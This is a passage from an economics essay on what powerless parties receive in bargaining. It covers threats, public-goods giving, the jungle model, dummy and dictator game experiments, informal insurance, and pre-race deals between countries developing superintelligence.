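By the same logic, H can lose what it already has. Suppose A and B have 50 each, and H has a garden worth 10. If only A can take the garden, A will leave it alone if its β is above 2/3. If B will take it whenever A doesn't, A will take it whatever its β is, because H loses the garden either way and A would rather be ahead of B than behind.

### H as a hostage

If B minds what happens to H, A can hurt B by hurting H. Suppose that harming H would cost A 5, and would be as bad for B as losing 30. Nash's formula for variable threats then moves the split in A's favour:

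| If talks fail | A has | B has | A's share of the deal | B's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves H alone | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| A harms H | 35 | −10 | 72.5 | 27.5 |

These shares are calculated from Nash's model for the running example and are not a published result. A gains 12.5, half the difference of 25 between B's loss and A's cost. If B cared twice as much, so that harm to H was as bad as losing 60, A would get 87.5 and B 12.5.

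If A and B agree, A doesn't harm H, but H may still be worse off. If B still gives away a tenth of its income, H gets 2.75 instead of 4. If B didn't care about H, A would have no reason to threaten H, because harming H would cost A 5 and put no pressure on B.

B can protect itself by protecting H. If a guard made reaching H cost A 30, A would gain nothing from the threat and the split would go back to 60 and 40. B would therefore pay up to 12.5 for the guard. B could also pretend not to care about H, and A might find it hard to tell, since a B who did care would have reason to deny it.

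As with the threat against H's savings, B may doubt that A would carry out this threat, unless A and B bargain often enough for A to have a reputation to protect.

If B merely enjoys giving, A can't use H as a hostage, because B loses nothing when someone else hurts H. But B also has no reason to pay for a guard to protect H.

### When several parties care

If A and B both care how well H lives, H's welfare is what economists call a public good, since both benefit from it no matter who pays. The standard analysis is *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which examines how much people contribute to a public good when each decides alone.

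Suppose each strong party would most like H to have a ninth of what it keeps for itself. (Its satisfaction is its own income to the power 0.9 times H's income to the power 0.1.) If only B could give, it would give H 4 of its 40. If only A could give, it would give 6 of its 60. If both can give, H gets 6 rather than 10, because once A has given 6, H already has more than a ninth of B's 40 and B gives nothing.

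A and B would both be happier if A gave 8 and B gave 2, so that H got 10. H gets exactly 10 under any agreement that A and B couldn't change to the benefit of both, even though neither counts H's own satisfaction separately. Without an agreement, neither has a reason to change what they give. A would give up each extra unit alone while B shared the benefit, and B can already enjoy what A gives.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, mention that economists have used this kind of uncoordinated giving as the threat point in models of how couples bargain. In the example, H is like a child who has no say but gets 10 if the parents agree and 6 if they don't.

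Taxes and transfers can have odd effects on what H gets. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list several of them:

- If a state takes 3 from A and gives it to H, A reduces its own gift by 3, and H still has 6.
- If A and B have 50 each, both give, but H gets only 5.3. Making the givers more equal has left H worse off.
- If A then has 52 and B has 48, H still gets 5.3, because A gives more and B gives less by the same amount.

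A tax on B works a little better because B wasn't giving anything. If the state takes 3 from B and gives it to H, A reduces its gift from 6 to 3.3, so H has 6.3 and most of B's money has in effect gone to A.

Now let H be the poor of a city, and suppose that everyone who could help has 50 and the same preferences as A and B:

| Possible givers | H gets if each decides alone | H gets if they all agree |
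|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 5,000 |

With a thousand possible givers, each gives less than 0.01. Each still cares as much and would give 5 if the others gave nothing, but takes into account what H will get from everyone else.

If a weak party's many sympathisers have different incomes, most of them give nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Faias and colleagues add that only the richest contribute when there are many possible givers. A weak party might therefore have thousands of sympathisers but depend on one or two of them.

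Andreoni took this as evidence against the model because real charities don't look like this, and he named the American Red Cross as one the model is unlikely to describe. He suggested that people also get a private satisfaction from giving, which he called a "warm glow". Someone who gives only for this satisfaction does not give less because others have given, so the thousand givers would give 5,000 without any agreement. Public support for H would then only partly replace private gifts.

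But a gift made for the giver's own satisfaction need not depend on how well off H is. If B simply likes to give away a tenth of its income, it would give H 4 whether H was starving or comfortable.

The givers may be able to do better by changing each other's incentives. Faias and colleagues report a result by Hal Varian, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, that two contributors can both gain if each pays part of the cost of the other's contributions. A matching scheme is a familiar example. But such an arrangement relies on the givers keeping their promises to each other, and H cannot hold them to those promises.

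### Wants that have a limit

H can get something even from parties who don't care about it, if they can use only so much. In the jungle model of Piccione and Rubinstein, the strong can take anything from the weak, but there is a limit to how much each person can consume. The strongest person takes the best things they can use, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody wants anything that a weaker person has.

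Suppose A and B bake 100 loaves, of which A can eat 50 and B can eat 30. H, the weakest, gets the remaining 20. H gets nothing if there are 80 loaves or fewer. If there are 200, H can have up to 120, as long as it can eat that many. So H's share grows with output here, although H contributes nothing to production.

H got nothing in the core because A and B could always do better by keeping everything for themselves. That argument depends on more always being better. A and B could still keep all 100 loaves, but they would have no use for the last 20.

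H gets the leftovers, which may not include what it most needs. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with two people and three goods: 1 unit of the first, 2.5 of the second and 2 of the third. The stronger person can consume at most 3 units in total and takes 1 of each good. This leaves the weaker person 1.5 units of the second good and 1 of the third, but none of the first, which the stronger person values most.

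In another of their examples, there are as many houses as people, and nobody can use more than one. The weakest person gets the house the others leave. It could be the worst one, or that person's favourite if the others have different tastes. If there were one house fewer, the weakest person would be homeless.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that, under standard assumptions, the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. An outcome in which the strong take everything and H starves can be efficient in this sense, because feeding H would mean taking something from the strong.

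Without limits on what people want, the strongest person would get everything, but Piccione and Rubinstein argue that such limits are realistic because people can only consume so much. They admit that assuming a limited desire for wealth isn't plausible, since people also want wealth for status, display and influence over how society divides things up. They leave these motives out, as standard models of markets do.

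That omission matters a great deal to H, because if A and B each want to be richer than the other, neither will ever have enough, and A gains by taking H's 20 loaves if it can sell them. A limit on how much bread A can eat protects H only if A can't exchange bread for something it still wants.

H isn't protected by A wanting each extra unit less than the last, either. Suppose the first unit is worth 50 to A, the second 25, the third 16.7, and so on down to 0.5 for the hundredth. If taking units requires no effort, A still takes all 100, because even the last one is worth something. If taking each unit requires effort equivalent to a loss of 1, A stops after 50. A still wants the other 50, but H keeps them because they aren't worth the effort of taking.

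The limits could instead describe how much a person can guard. A strong person with more land than they could patrol might have to leave some to others. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this reading for part of their analysis but warn that it undermines their efficiency result, because the strong would still want what they could not hold.

### When the strong can use what the weak hold

Even if the strong don't want to consume what H holds, they may take it to make something else. Suppose A and B have eaten all the bread they want and H still has enough grain for 20 loaves. If A finds a way to make fuel from grain, and needs 40 loaves' worth for the fuel it wants, it will take all of H's grain. If A needs only 15 loaves' worth, H keeps enough for 5.

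H's grain is therefore safe only if A has enough of everything it could make from the grain. Each new use adds another want that has to be satisfied first. The same is true of H's land, which A might ignore as farmland but take for a reservoir.

Piccione and Rubinstein extend their model to production in much this way. They replace the fixed stock of goods with a set of combinations that the economy can produce. A stronger person can change what the economy makes at a weaker person's expense. They assume that if the economy can make a little more of a good at all, it can do so by making less of any other single good. This holds, for example, if every good requires the same input, such as energy. Making anything for H then reduces what could be made for A, and A will leave goods to H only once A has reached its own limit.

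The inputs can include people's labour. In his closing comments, Rubinstein rejects the idea that labour is an exception that the strong can't take, and points to the long history of slavery. If the strong can order people to work, someone whose work is useful may therefore be worse off in the jungle than someone whose work is useless.

H may lose what it has even when A has everything it wants, because A doesn't care how its wants are met. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that there may be several ways to produce everything the strongest person can use, and the one this person chooses need not be the best for the others. For example, A might be able to heat its house with either coal that nobody else needs or wood from the forest where H lives. If both cost A the same, it might burn the wood.

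A very small amount of concern would save the forest, since burning coal costs A nothing extra. If coal instead cost A 1 more than wood, A would spare the forest only if it minded the loss of H's forest at least as much as losing 1.

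## What people give to someone who cannot refuse

A formula can describe concern for H, but we cannot learn from it how much concern people have. Experimenters have tried to measure this by giving people money and letting them share it with someone who has no say in the split. The powerless person's average share ranges from almost nothing to about half, depending on how the experiment is set up.

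Many of these experiments build on the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, but real responders often turn small offers down. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) cites an experiment in which American responders rejected offers of 30% or less at least half the time. A proposer may therefore make a generous offer out of kindness or just out of fear of rejection.

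Werner Güth and Eric van Damme separated these motives by adding a dummy, a third player who receives whatever the proposer assigns and has no decision to make. A proposer has no reason to fear the dummy, so something else must explain whatever the dummy gets.

### A dummy beside someone with a veto

In Güth and van Damme's *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining; An Experimental Study* (1993), 216 students at the University of Tilburg in the Netherlands divided 120 points in groups of three, six or nine times, with changing partners. The proposer had to assign at least 5 points to each of the other two players, the responder and the dummy. If the responder rejected the proposal, all three got nothing. The proposer and the responder therefore needed each other to make a deal, and the dummy, like H, added nothing.

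Güth and van Damme varied what the responder could see before deciding. The shares below are for experienced players, and the rejections are from the sessions in which each group met all three conditions:

| What the responder saw | Responder's share | Dummy's share | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares | about 40 | about 10 | 1 of 108 |
| Only the responder's own share | about 40 | close to 5 | 3 of 108 |
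| Only the dummy's share | very little | more than the responder's | 18 of 108 |

When the responder could see all three shares, the proposer kept about 70 points, or 58%, and the dummy got about 8%. When the responder could not see the dummy's share, proposers cut it almost to the minimum and kept the difference. They had apparently been giving the dummy 5 points above the minimum to satisfy the responder.

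Experienced responders never rejected an offer purely because the dummy's share was low. Kagel and Wolfe quote the finding, from the version of the study published in 1998, that no rejection was due to this.

The dummy did better when its share was the only one the responder could see. Responders then treated it as a clue to their own share. They rejected some offers that gave the dummy very little, which suggested a greedy proposer, and some that gave it a lot, which suggested a proposer who was only pretending to be generous. Proposers had a reason to treat the dummy well because the responder had nothing else to judge them by. A restaurant owner who hands out leftovers at the front door, where the diners can see, may have a similar motive. H can gain from this kind of generosity without having any power, as long as someone with power sees it.

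Proposers also demanded more for themselves as they gained experience. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers had no intrinsic interest in fair results. The averages for experienced players fit that conclusion, but they may not reveal a minority who kept giving.

### Newspaper readers

Güth later took a three-person ultimatum game out of the laboratory. With Carsten Schmidt and Matthias Sutter, he invited readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit* to say how they would divide DM 1,200, worth about €610, between a proposer, a responder and a dummy. The newspaper received more than 5,000 valid entries. Three divisions accounted for about four fifths of them:

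| Proposer | Responder | Dummy | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 54.9% |
| 600 | 500 | 100 | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 9.1% |

The dummy got about 24% on average, three times its share in Tilburg. The readers who chose 600, 500 and 100 made much the same split as experienced Tilburg proposers, giving the responder a large share to win consent and leaving the dummy 8%. But more than three times as many readers chose an equal split.

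Practice probably explains part of the gap. Tilburg proposers could learn over several rounds that responders did not reject offers for giving the dummy too little. A reader who decides only once has no such evidence, and an equal split is the offer least likely to be rejected. Some readers may have given the dummy 400 because they were unsure what a responder would accept.

Readers also made their choices before they knew which role they would have. Grech, Nax and Soos treat experiments with this uncertainty as a separate type when they compare studies of giving. A selfish reader had no reason to be more generous under it, since the proposal counted only if that reader became the proposer. But someone who has just imagined being the dummy may find it harder to leave the dummy with 100.

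The readers' generosity was also unlikely to cost them money, because the newspaper did not pay every group of three. Doing so would have cost it more than DM 2 million.

The difference between readers and students seems to matter less. Readers who answered by post or fax were less selfish than those who answered over the internet, and older readers and women cared more about equal shares. But Güth, Schmidt and Sutter found the readers' entries rather similar to decisions that students made in a laboratory. This suggests that the Tilburg dummies did so badly more because of the repeated rounds than because of the kind of people taking part.

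Where the proposer comes from can still make a difference. Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, ran a game with a dummy at several sites, sometimes mixing players from different sites in one group. Only the proposer knew whether there were 80 or 120 to divide, so the others could not be certain when a proposer was being greedy. Proposers' selfishness varied significantly between sites, but neither proposers nor responders paid much attention to where the other players came from. The dummy's prospects therefore depended more on the proposer's site than on the dummy's own.

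### Refusing on someone else's behalf

H would be better off if B turned down any deal with A that left H with too little. The Tilburg responders could have done this for the dummy and didn't, but rejecting an offer was a poor way to help. Suppose the proposer keeps 70 and offers 40 to the responder and 10 to the dummy. If the responder rejects this because the dummy gets too little, the responder loses 40 and the dummy loses 10. Even someone who cared a great deal about the dummy might therefore accept.

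Kagel and Wolfe tested whether responders take a third player's payoff into account at all. A proposer split $15 with two other players, one of whom was then chosen at random to accept or reject the offer. If the responder rejected it, the responder and the proposer got nothing, but the third player received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session.

Suppose the proposer offers to keep $9 and give $3 each to the responder and the bystander, and the bystander gets a $12 prize if the responder rejects. A responder who accepts gets $3 and is $6 behind the proposer, while one who rejects gets nothing and is $12 behind the bystander. Someone who dislikes being behind others, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula assumes, should therefore accept. The formula predicted acceptance for 193 of the 200 responses in the $12 session, but responders rejected 39 of those offers.

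The size of the prize had little effect on how often responders rejected offers. They rejected 21% of offers when the bystander would get nothing, 15% when it would get $1, 18% when it would get $3 and 22% when it would get $12. They responded mainly to their own share, rejecting 80% of offers below $2.50 and 12% of the rest.

In another session, a rejection cost the bystander $10 of the $15 that everyone received at the start. Responders rejected 14% of offers, and after allowing for the amounts offered, Kagel and Wolfe found no significant difference from the other sessions. With only 21 participants, the session could have missed a moderate effect, but the result suggests that people angry with the proposer did not much mind hurting someone else, so an angry B may be as dangerous to H as an indifferent one.

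Proposers in this experiment treated the bystander much better than those in Tilburg treated the dummy. They kept about $7.25 on average, which left about $3.90, or 26%, for each of the others. They did not know which of the two would be able to reject the offer, so they couldn't favor that one, and 71% of offers gave both the same amount. H would also gain if A had to make an offer before knowing whether B or H would hold the veto.

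Generosity also cost these proposers very little. After allowing for rejections, proposers who asked for $7 and offered the others $4 each earned $6.24 on average, about 20 cents less than the $6.44 earned by those who asked for $10 and offered $2.50 each.

Some responders do consider what another responder gets. In *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Riedl and Výrašteková (2002) had a proposer make an offer to two responders, either of whom could reduce the proposer's payoff to zero by rejecting it. About half the responders set a minimum for themselves and ignored the other responder's share. Of the rest, some rejected offers that gave the other responder too little, and some rejected offers that gave the other too much. A party in H's position could therefore lose support by receiving too large a share.

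Both responders in that game had a veto. The evidence is less encouraging for a party that the others can leave out. Riedl and Výrašteková report an earlier experiment by Akira Okada and Riedl in which the proposer could choose to bargain with only one of two responders. Proposers readily left one out when that earned them more, and the included responder did not punish them for it.

People are more willing to act for a stranger when doing so does not cost the stranger anything. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, an observer watched one person divide money with another, who had no say. The observer could then spend their own money to take three times as much from the divider. Almost two thirds of observers punished divisions that gave the recipient less than half. They had less to lose than a Tilburg responder because they could spend as little as they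 liked, and punishing did not reduce the recipient's share.

The recipient gained nothing from the punishment itself, and benefited only if people gave more because they expected it. In the running example, B would be poorly suited to the observer's role, because B gets part of whatever A does not give to H.

Linking H's share to the share of someone who can refuse may work better. In an early three-person game by Harmen Oppewal and Tougareva, a third person shared in what the accepting player received. Players offered 20.3% more than was typical in two-person games. Those two-person games were other people's experiments and may have differed in other ways, but a proposer has reason to offer more if the responder must share the money. Similarly, children may have no power over a parent's employer, but they benefit from the parent's power to negotiate a wage.

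### When nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient. The recipient has to accept the decision, so a selfish dictator gives nothing.

Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011). Dictators gave away about 28% on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half and about 5% gave everything. The average therefore describes few dictators, and how much a recipient gets depends largely on which dictator they are paired with.

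A recipient facing a dictator does better than a dummy facing an experienced proposer, though neither can refuse. One reason may be that the Tilburg proposers had to give the responder about a third to get anything at all, and made up for part of it by giving less to the dummy. In the running example, B's claim on A may reduce what A is willing to give H.

Giving also depends on how anonymous the players are. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith found that it fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear a little about them, the average gift rose to 52%. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy told the players one another's family names, and giving rose from 18% to 27%. The names had no effect in their ultimatum games, where the recipient could refuse. Hume's creatures would do better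 with masters who knew them personally than with masters who made decisions about them from a distance.

### When the dictator can also take

The rules of an ordinary dictator game protect the recipient, because the dictator can choose how much to give but cannot take anything. Bargaining theory has no such protection, and in the limiting case A can take H's hut and garden whenever it likes.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, ran a dictator game that comes closer to this. Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received $5 more. In the basic version, a dictator could give away up to $5. In other versions, the dictator could also take $1 or up to $5 from the recipient. In the last version, both people first earned their money, $10 for the dictator and $5 for the recipient, by sorting post for a charity for half an hour.

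| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Recipient had at the end | Recipient would have had from a selfish dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $6.33 | $5 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $5.33 | $4 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.52 | $0 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had earned their money | 47 | 6% | $4.00 | $0 |

In the basic version, 71% of dictators gave. That proportion fell by half when dictators could also take one dollar from the recipient, and giving almost disappeared when they could take five. If dictators gave because they wanted the recipient to have more, the option to take should have affected only those who gave nothing.

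List argues that dictators who can only give look completely selfish if they give nothing, but once taking is allowed, they can leave the recipient's money alone and still feel decent. Nicholas Bardsley had already found the same pattern in an experiment published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

Engel's analysis found no significant effect of the option to take. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of attempts to reproduce published research, lists a reanalysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann (2014). They confirmed most of Engel's results but traced this one to how he had coded the experiments, and found a large and statistically significant effect.

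List's results can also be read as more favourable to the recipient. In the first three versions, the dictators could have left the recipient with $5, $4 or nothing, and on average they left $1.33, $1.33 and $2.52 more than that. This is between 22% and 27% of the money they were free to keep, close to Engel's average for ordinary dictator games. Dictators may leave people about a quarter of whatever they are free to take. But here, too, individual dictators differed widely from the average, and when they could take $5, half of them took at least $4.50.

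Recipients who had earned their money kept much more of it. Two thirds of the dictators in the last version neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of the 47 took money. In later experiments that kept the possible final payoffs the same, recipients also tended to end up with more when they merely held the money at the start and the dictator had to take it from them. People apparently feel worse about taking than good about giving. H may therefore be safer if A thinks of the garden as H's, even though no one can stop A from taking it.

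People also give less when they have earned the money. In the running example A and B produce the 100 themselves and H starts with nothing, so the closest experiments are those in which only the dictator has earned anything. In experiments by Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren in 2002, about three quarters of dictators who had earned their money kept all of it, and more than nine in ten did so when the experimenters could not identify them. Some still gave, but H's share would probably be much closer to zero than to 28%.

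Giving away $2 out of $10 costs a person little, so these results are weak evidence of how the same person would divide a year's income. There is direct evidence that large sums change behaviour in ultimatum games. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran them in poor villages in India with sums worth up to many months' pay, and responders rejected almost nothing at the highest stakes. A responder who would never refuse so much money would not protect a dummy either.

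The laboratory setting also prompts people to give. List points out that an experimenter hands a student money and then asks whether the student would like to share it, and that people seldom send anonymous cash to strangers elsewhere. The experiments do show that not everyone with complete power over another person will keep everything. They don't show what fraction A would leave H out of a large sum, over many years, with nobody watching. The participants could also easily have had each other's roles, whereas Hume's masters knew that they would never be in the position of his creatures.

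### A little power or none

In most of the models, H's share falls smoothly to zero as H loses its power to harm or to withhold. Experiments can test this by changing how much a rejection matters. In a version of the ultimatum game that the psychologist Ramzi Suleiman introduced in 1996, a rejection reduces both players' payoffs by a set percentage. If that percentage is 10% and the proposer offers 20 out of 100, rejecting the offer leaves the responder with 18 instead of 20 and the proposer with 72 instead of 80. A 100% reduction gives the ordinary ultimatum game, and a 0% reduction gives a dictator game, in which the responder is powerless.

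In *Less power or powerless* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified ultimatum game to vary the recipient's power. Offers fell as the recipient's power fell, as bargaining theory predicts, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. Handgraaf and colleagues attribute this rise to allocators no longer seeing the recipient as an opponent to bargain with and instead feeling responsible for them.

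The recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less, and were especially unwilling to have none, because they thought less power would bring them less money. In this experiment they were wrong when comparing no power with a little, but the preference is still reasonable, because a powerless recipient has to rely on the other party's feeling and has nothing to fall back on if it fades.

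The Tilburg dummies were also completely powerless, but they got very little. They may have done worse than the recipients in Handgraaf's game because the proposers also had an opponent to deal with, and were already thinking about what they could get away with. H might therefore do better with a single strong party that feels responsible for it than with two strong parties bargaining with each other. No one seems to have tested this directly by adding a rival to Handgraaf's game.

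The extortion examples gave H a reason to want to be able to do as much damage as A, but these experiments suggest that being able to do only a tenth as much might leave H worse off than being able to do none. A threat to reduce A's payoff by 1 may be enough to make A treat H as an opponent but too small to win H anything in the bargaining.

### Judges with no stake in the result

So far, the people dividing the money have wanted some of it for themselves. Their behaviour tests the forecast that H gets nothing, but not whether people accept the null player axiom as a rule of fairness, because someone who thinks H deserves a share may still keep it.

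Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen tested the rule itself in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*. They showed a participant, called the Decision Maker, a list of what each possible group among three other people was worth, much like the table for A, B and H, and asked how the three should share the total. The Decision Maker was dividing money among the others and gained nothing by favouring any of them.

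De Clippel and Rozen found that a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division best described Decision Makers' choices, though with a good deal of noise. Such mixtures are called egalitarian Shapley values, and other economists had derived them from axioms. Decision Makers would have chosen the Shapley value itself if they had accepted all of Shapley's axioms, and would have divided the money equally if they had ignored contributions altogether.

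Any weight on equal division gives something to a player who adds nothing. In the running example, a Decision Maker who put half the weight on equal division and half on the Shapley value would give A 46.7, B 36.7 and H 16.7. De Clippel and Rozen used a Just Deserts index to measure how far each choice went from equal division toward the Shapley value. This Decision Maker's index would be 0.5.

The index varied between people and between lists. Some Decision Makers came close to the Shapley value and others stayed close to equal division. But when de Clippel and Rozen averaged all the recommendations for a list, the compromise between the two was much the same from one list to the next. A group of judges who vote on H's share may therefore be more predictable than any one of them.

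The axiom that gives H zero is therefore a poor description of what these impartial judges thought fair. Their view cannot refute the axiom, but it does mean we can't accept the axiom on the grounds that everyone already believes it. Unlike the judges, though, A and B would be giving away their own money, and in the experiments where dictators had earned their money, most of them kept it.

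## Insurance among parties that may lose their strength

A strong party that expects it may later be weak has an insurance motive to help the weak now, so that others will help it later, even if it cares only about itself. This motive can arise among neighbours, who deal with each other for years, because the one who is strong this year may be weak the next. Dictator experiments leave it out, since the dictator divides the money once and never meets the recipient again.

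Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, pointed out that people in many societies have relied on gifts in hard times, although no "gift police" made anyone give. In his model, two people receive random shares of a fixed amount of food in every period, forever. They cannot store the food, but each can give some to the other. Neither can make a binding promise.

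If one party refuses to give, the worst it faces is that the other never gives again. An arrangement can therefore last only if whoever is strong today does at least as well by keeping to it as by taking everything now and getting no help later.

Suppose that in each period a coin toss gives either A or B 100 and leaves the other with nothing. A party's satisfaction is the square root of what it consumes, so 100 is worth 10, 50 is worth about 7.07 and nothing is worth 0. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a party gives to satisfaction one period from now relative to the same satisfaction today. Over an endless future, the present period has a share of 1 − δ of the total weight, and all later periods together have a share of δ.

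If A and B always split equally, each gets 7.07 in every period. A strong party that refuses gets 10 today and an average of 5 afterwards, since it will be weak half the time with nobody to help it. The equal split lasts if

7.07 ≥ (1 − δ) × 10 + δ × 5,

which is true when δ is at least about 0.59.

Kocherlakota gives the same example with a discount factor of 0.5, where the equal split fails but a smaller gift works. If the strong party keeps 64 and gives 36, it gets 8 when strong and 6 when weak, an average of 7. Keeping to this arrangement is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5, and so is breaking it, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5. A strong party will therefore give up to 36 but no more. Even at a discount factor of 0.1 it will give about 1.1, because a small amount is worth so much to someone with nothing.

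*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) found that people who are patient enough eventually become fully insured under any efficient arrangement, while less patient people never do. In the example with a discount factor of 0.5, A and B end up exchanging 36 regardless of who had the better terms at the start.

The model shows only which arrangements could last. One of these is no sharing at all, because A has no reason to give if A expects nothing from B, and the same is true of B. Kocherlakota did not try to explain how people would arrive at a better arrangement.

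The motive also depends on how the parties feel about risk. If A valued money in proportion to its amount, an equal split would be worth 50 in each period. Refusing would be worth (1 − δ) × 100 + δ × 50, which is more than 50 at any discount factor below 1, so A would never share.

### Why exclusion has to hurt

The threat to stop helping works only on a party that would be worse off without the help. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, note that access to savings can destroy an arrangement like this, because a villager with a suitable savings account could live on it in bad years and would no longer need the neighbours. They leave such accounts out of their model because they do not think most villagers have them. They also allow for other penalties, such as stigma or a scolding from the village council.

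Ligon and colleagues tested the model on three villages in India. If households insured one another fully, a household's consumption would depend only on how the whole village was doing, but earlier work had shown that its own income mattered too. Adding the temptation to refuse to share explained how consumption responded to income, but not how it varied between rich and poor households. Wealthier households tended to consume less than the model predicted, so poorer ones may have received more than self-interest alone would give them.

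Ligon and colleagues also mention research on rice farmers in the Philippines, who insured each other within networks of friends and relatives. A household can therefore live in a village where insurance is common without taking part in it.

Legal protection for the weak can reduce sharing, as savings can. Suppose a law guarantees the weak party 10 in every period. A party that refuses to share then gets a utility of 9.49 when strong and 3.16 when weak, an average of 6.32. The law raises the discount factor needed for an equal split from about 0.59 to about 0.76. At a discount factor of 0.6, the weak party would get 50 without the law. With the law, the strong party will give up only 22, because being weak and alone is no longer so bad.

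Dixit, Grossman and Gul found something similar in politics. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, they modelled two parties that share a fixed amount in every period, with the party in power deciding the split. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), they found that supermajority requirements, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can reduce compromise.

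They also found that two governing parties with equal strength today may get different shares if one has been stronger at some point since it took office. A rule from labour economics may explain this. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) studied a firm that insures a worker against swings in the market wage when either can walk away at any time. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages that both sides will accept, and the contract wage changes only as much as needed to fall within that range.

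Suppose both sides will accept a wage between 17 and 22 when the market pays 20, and between 24 and 32 when it pays 30. A worker who starts at 20 gets a raise to 24 when the market rises to 30, because otherwise the worker would leave. When the market falls back to 20, the wage falls only to 22, so the worker still earns more than at the start because of that brief period of strength.

### When one party is almost always strong

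The coin toss gave A and B the same chance of being strong. Now let A face H, and let A hold the 100 in all but a fraction p of periods. A gives H an amount t whenever A is strong, and H gives A an amount s whenever H is strong. A will keep to this if

(1 − δp) × (10 − √(100 − t)) ≤ δp × √s.

The left side is the satisfaction A loses by giving, today and in every later period when it is strong. The right side is what A gains from H's help when it is weak.

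If A has a 1% chance of being weak in any period, and the discount factor is 0.99, the condition becomes

0.9901 × (10 − √(100 − t)) ≤ 0.0099 × √s.

If H gives back the same amount as it receives, A will give at most about 0.04 out of 100. H can get more help by promising more in return. Because H is weak 99% of the time, it would give all 100 on the rare occasions when it is strong in exchange for steady help the rest of the time. On those terms, A will give as much as 1.99.

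| Chance that A is weak in any period | Most A will give if H returns the same amount | Most A will give if H returns all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A's chance of being weak falls tenfold, the gift in the last column also falls about tenfold. The gift in the middle column falls about a hundredfold, because H's return gift also shrinks. If A has no chance of being weak, A gives nothing, whatever H promises, because A would never collect.

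These numbers are for the case where A's weakness lasts one period at a time. If A instead has a 1% chance of losing its strength to H in any period, and the loser has a 1% chance of regaining it in each period after that, a party that becomes weak stays weak for 100 periods on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, an equal split now lasts, because sharing is worth 707 to A over the whole future and keeping everything is worth 668. A's chance of losing its strength in the next period is still 1%, but it can expect to be weak for much more of the future.

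However, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, found that when the long-run balance between the parties is fixed, more ways of sharing without waste can last if power changes hands more often. A party that expects to stay in power longer is more tempted to exploit it. For A and B at a discount factor of 0.9, an equal split lasts if they have a 10% chance of swapping places in each period, but fails if the chance is 5%.

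In every example except the table's last row, H sometimes controls the 100, so it is not a null player. Two strong parties that insure each other might also cover a party that can never repay, but they would need a reason other than what that party could do for them.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Strength may also change only once. Nobody can then threaten to withhold help later, but the parties may still want a deal beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each country could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of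 them.

With the square-root measure, a sure 20 out of 100 is worth 4.47, and a 20% chance of 100 is worth 2. A country with that chance would accept any guarantee above 4. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would accept anything above 64. So the two could agree on any division that gives the country less likely to win between 4 and 36.

Once the race is over, the winner can have 100 and gains nothing by handing over 20. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the opportunity for a deal closes when the winner becomes known. They think the same is true inside a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government, but people who begin to see that they could be in that group will resist the restrictions. An early deal therefore faces a commitment problem, because it needs something that will still bind the winner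 later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase John Rawls made famous. Rawls asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society, so they had to consider every place, including the worst. Real uncertainty makes people consider only the places they might end up in. If A is certain to win, it has no reason to offer H anything. If H has a 1% chance of winning, A will leave H at most 1.99, much as in the repeated game.

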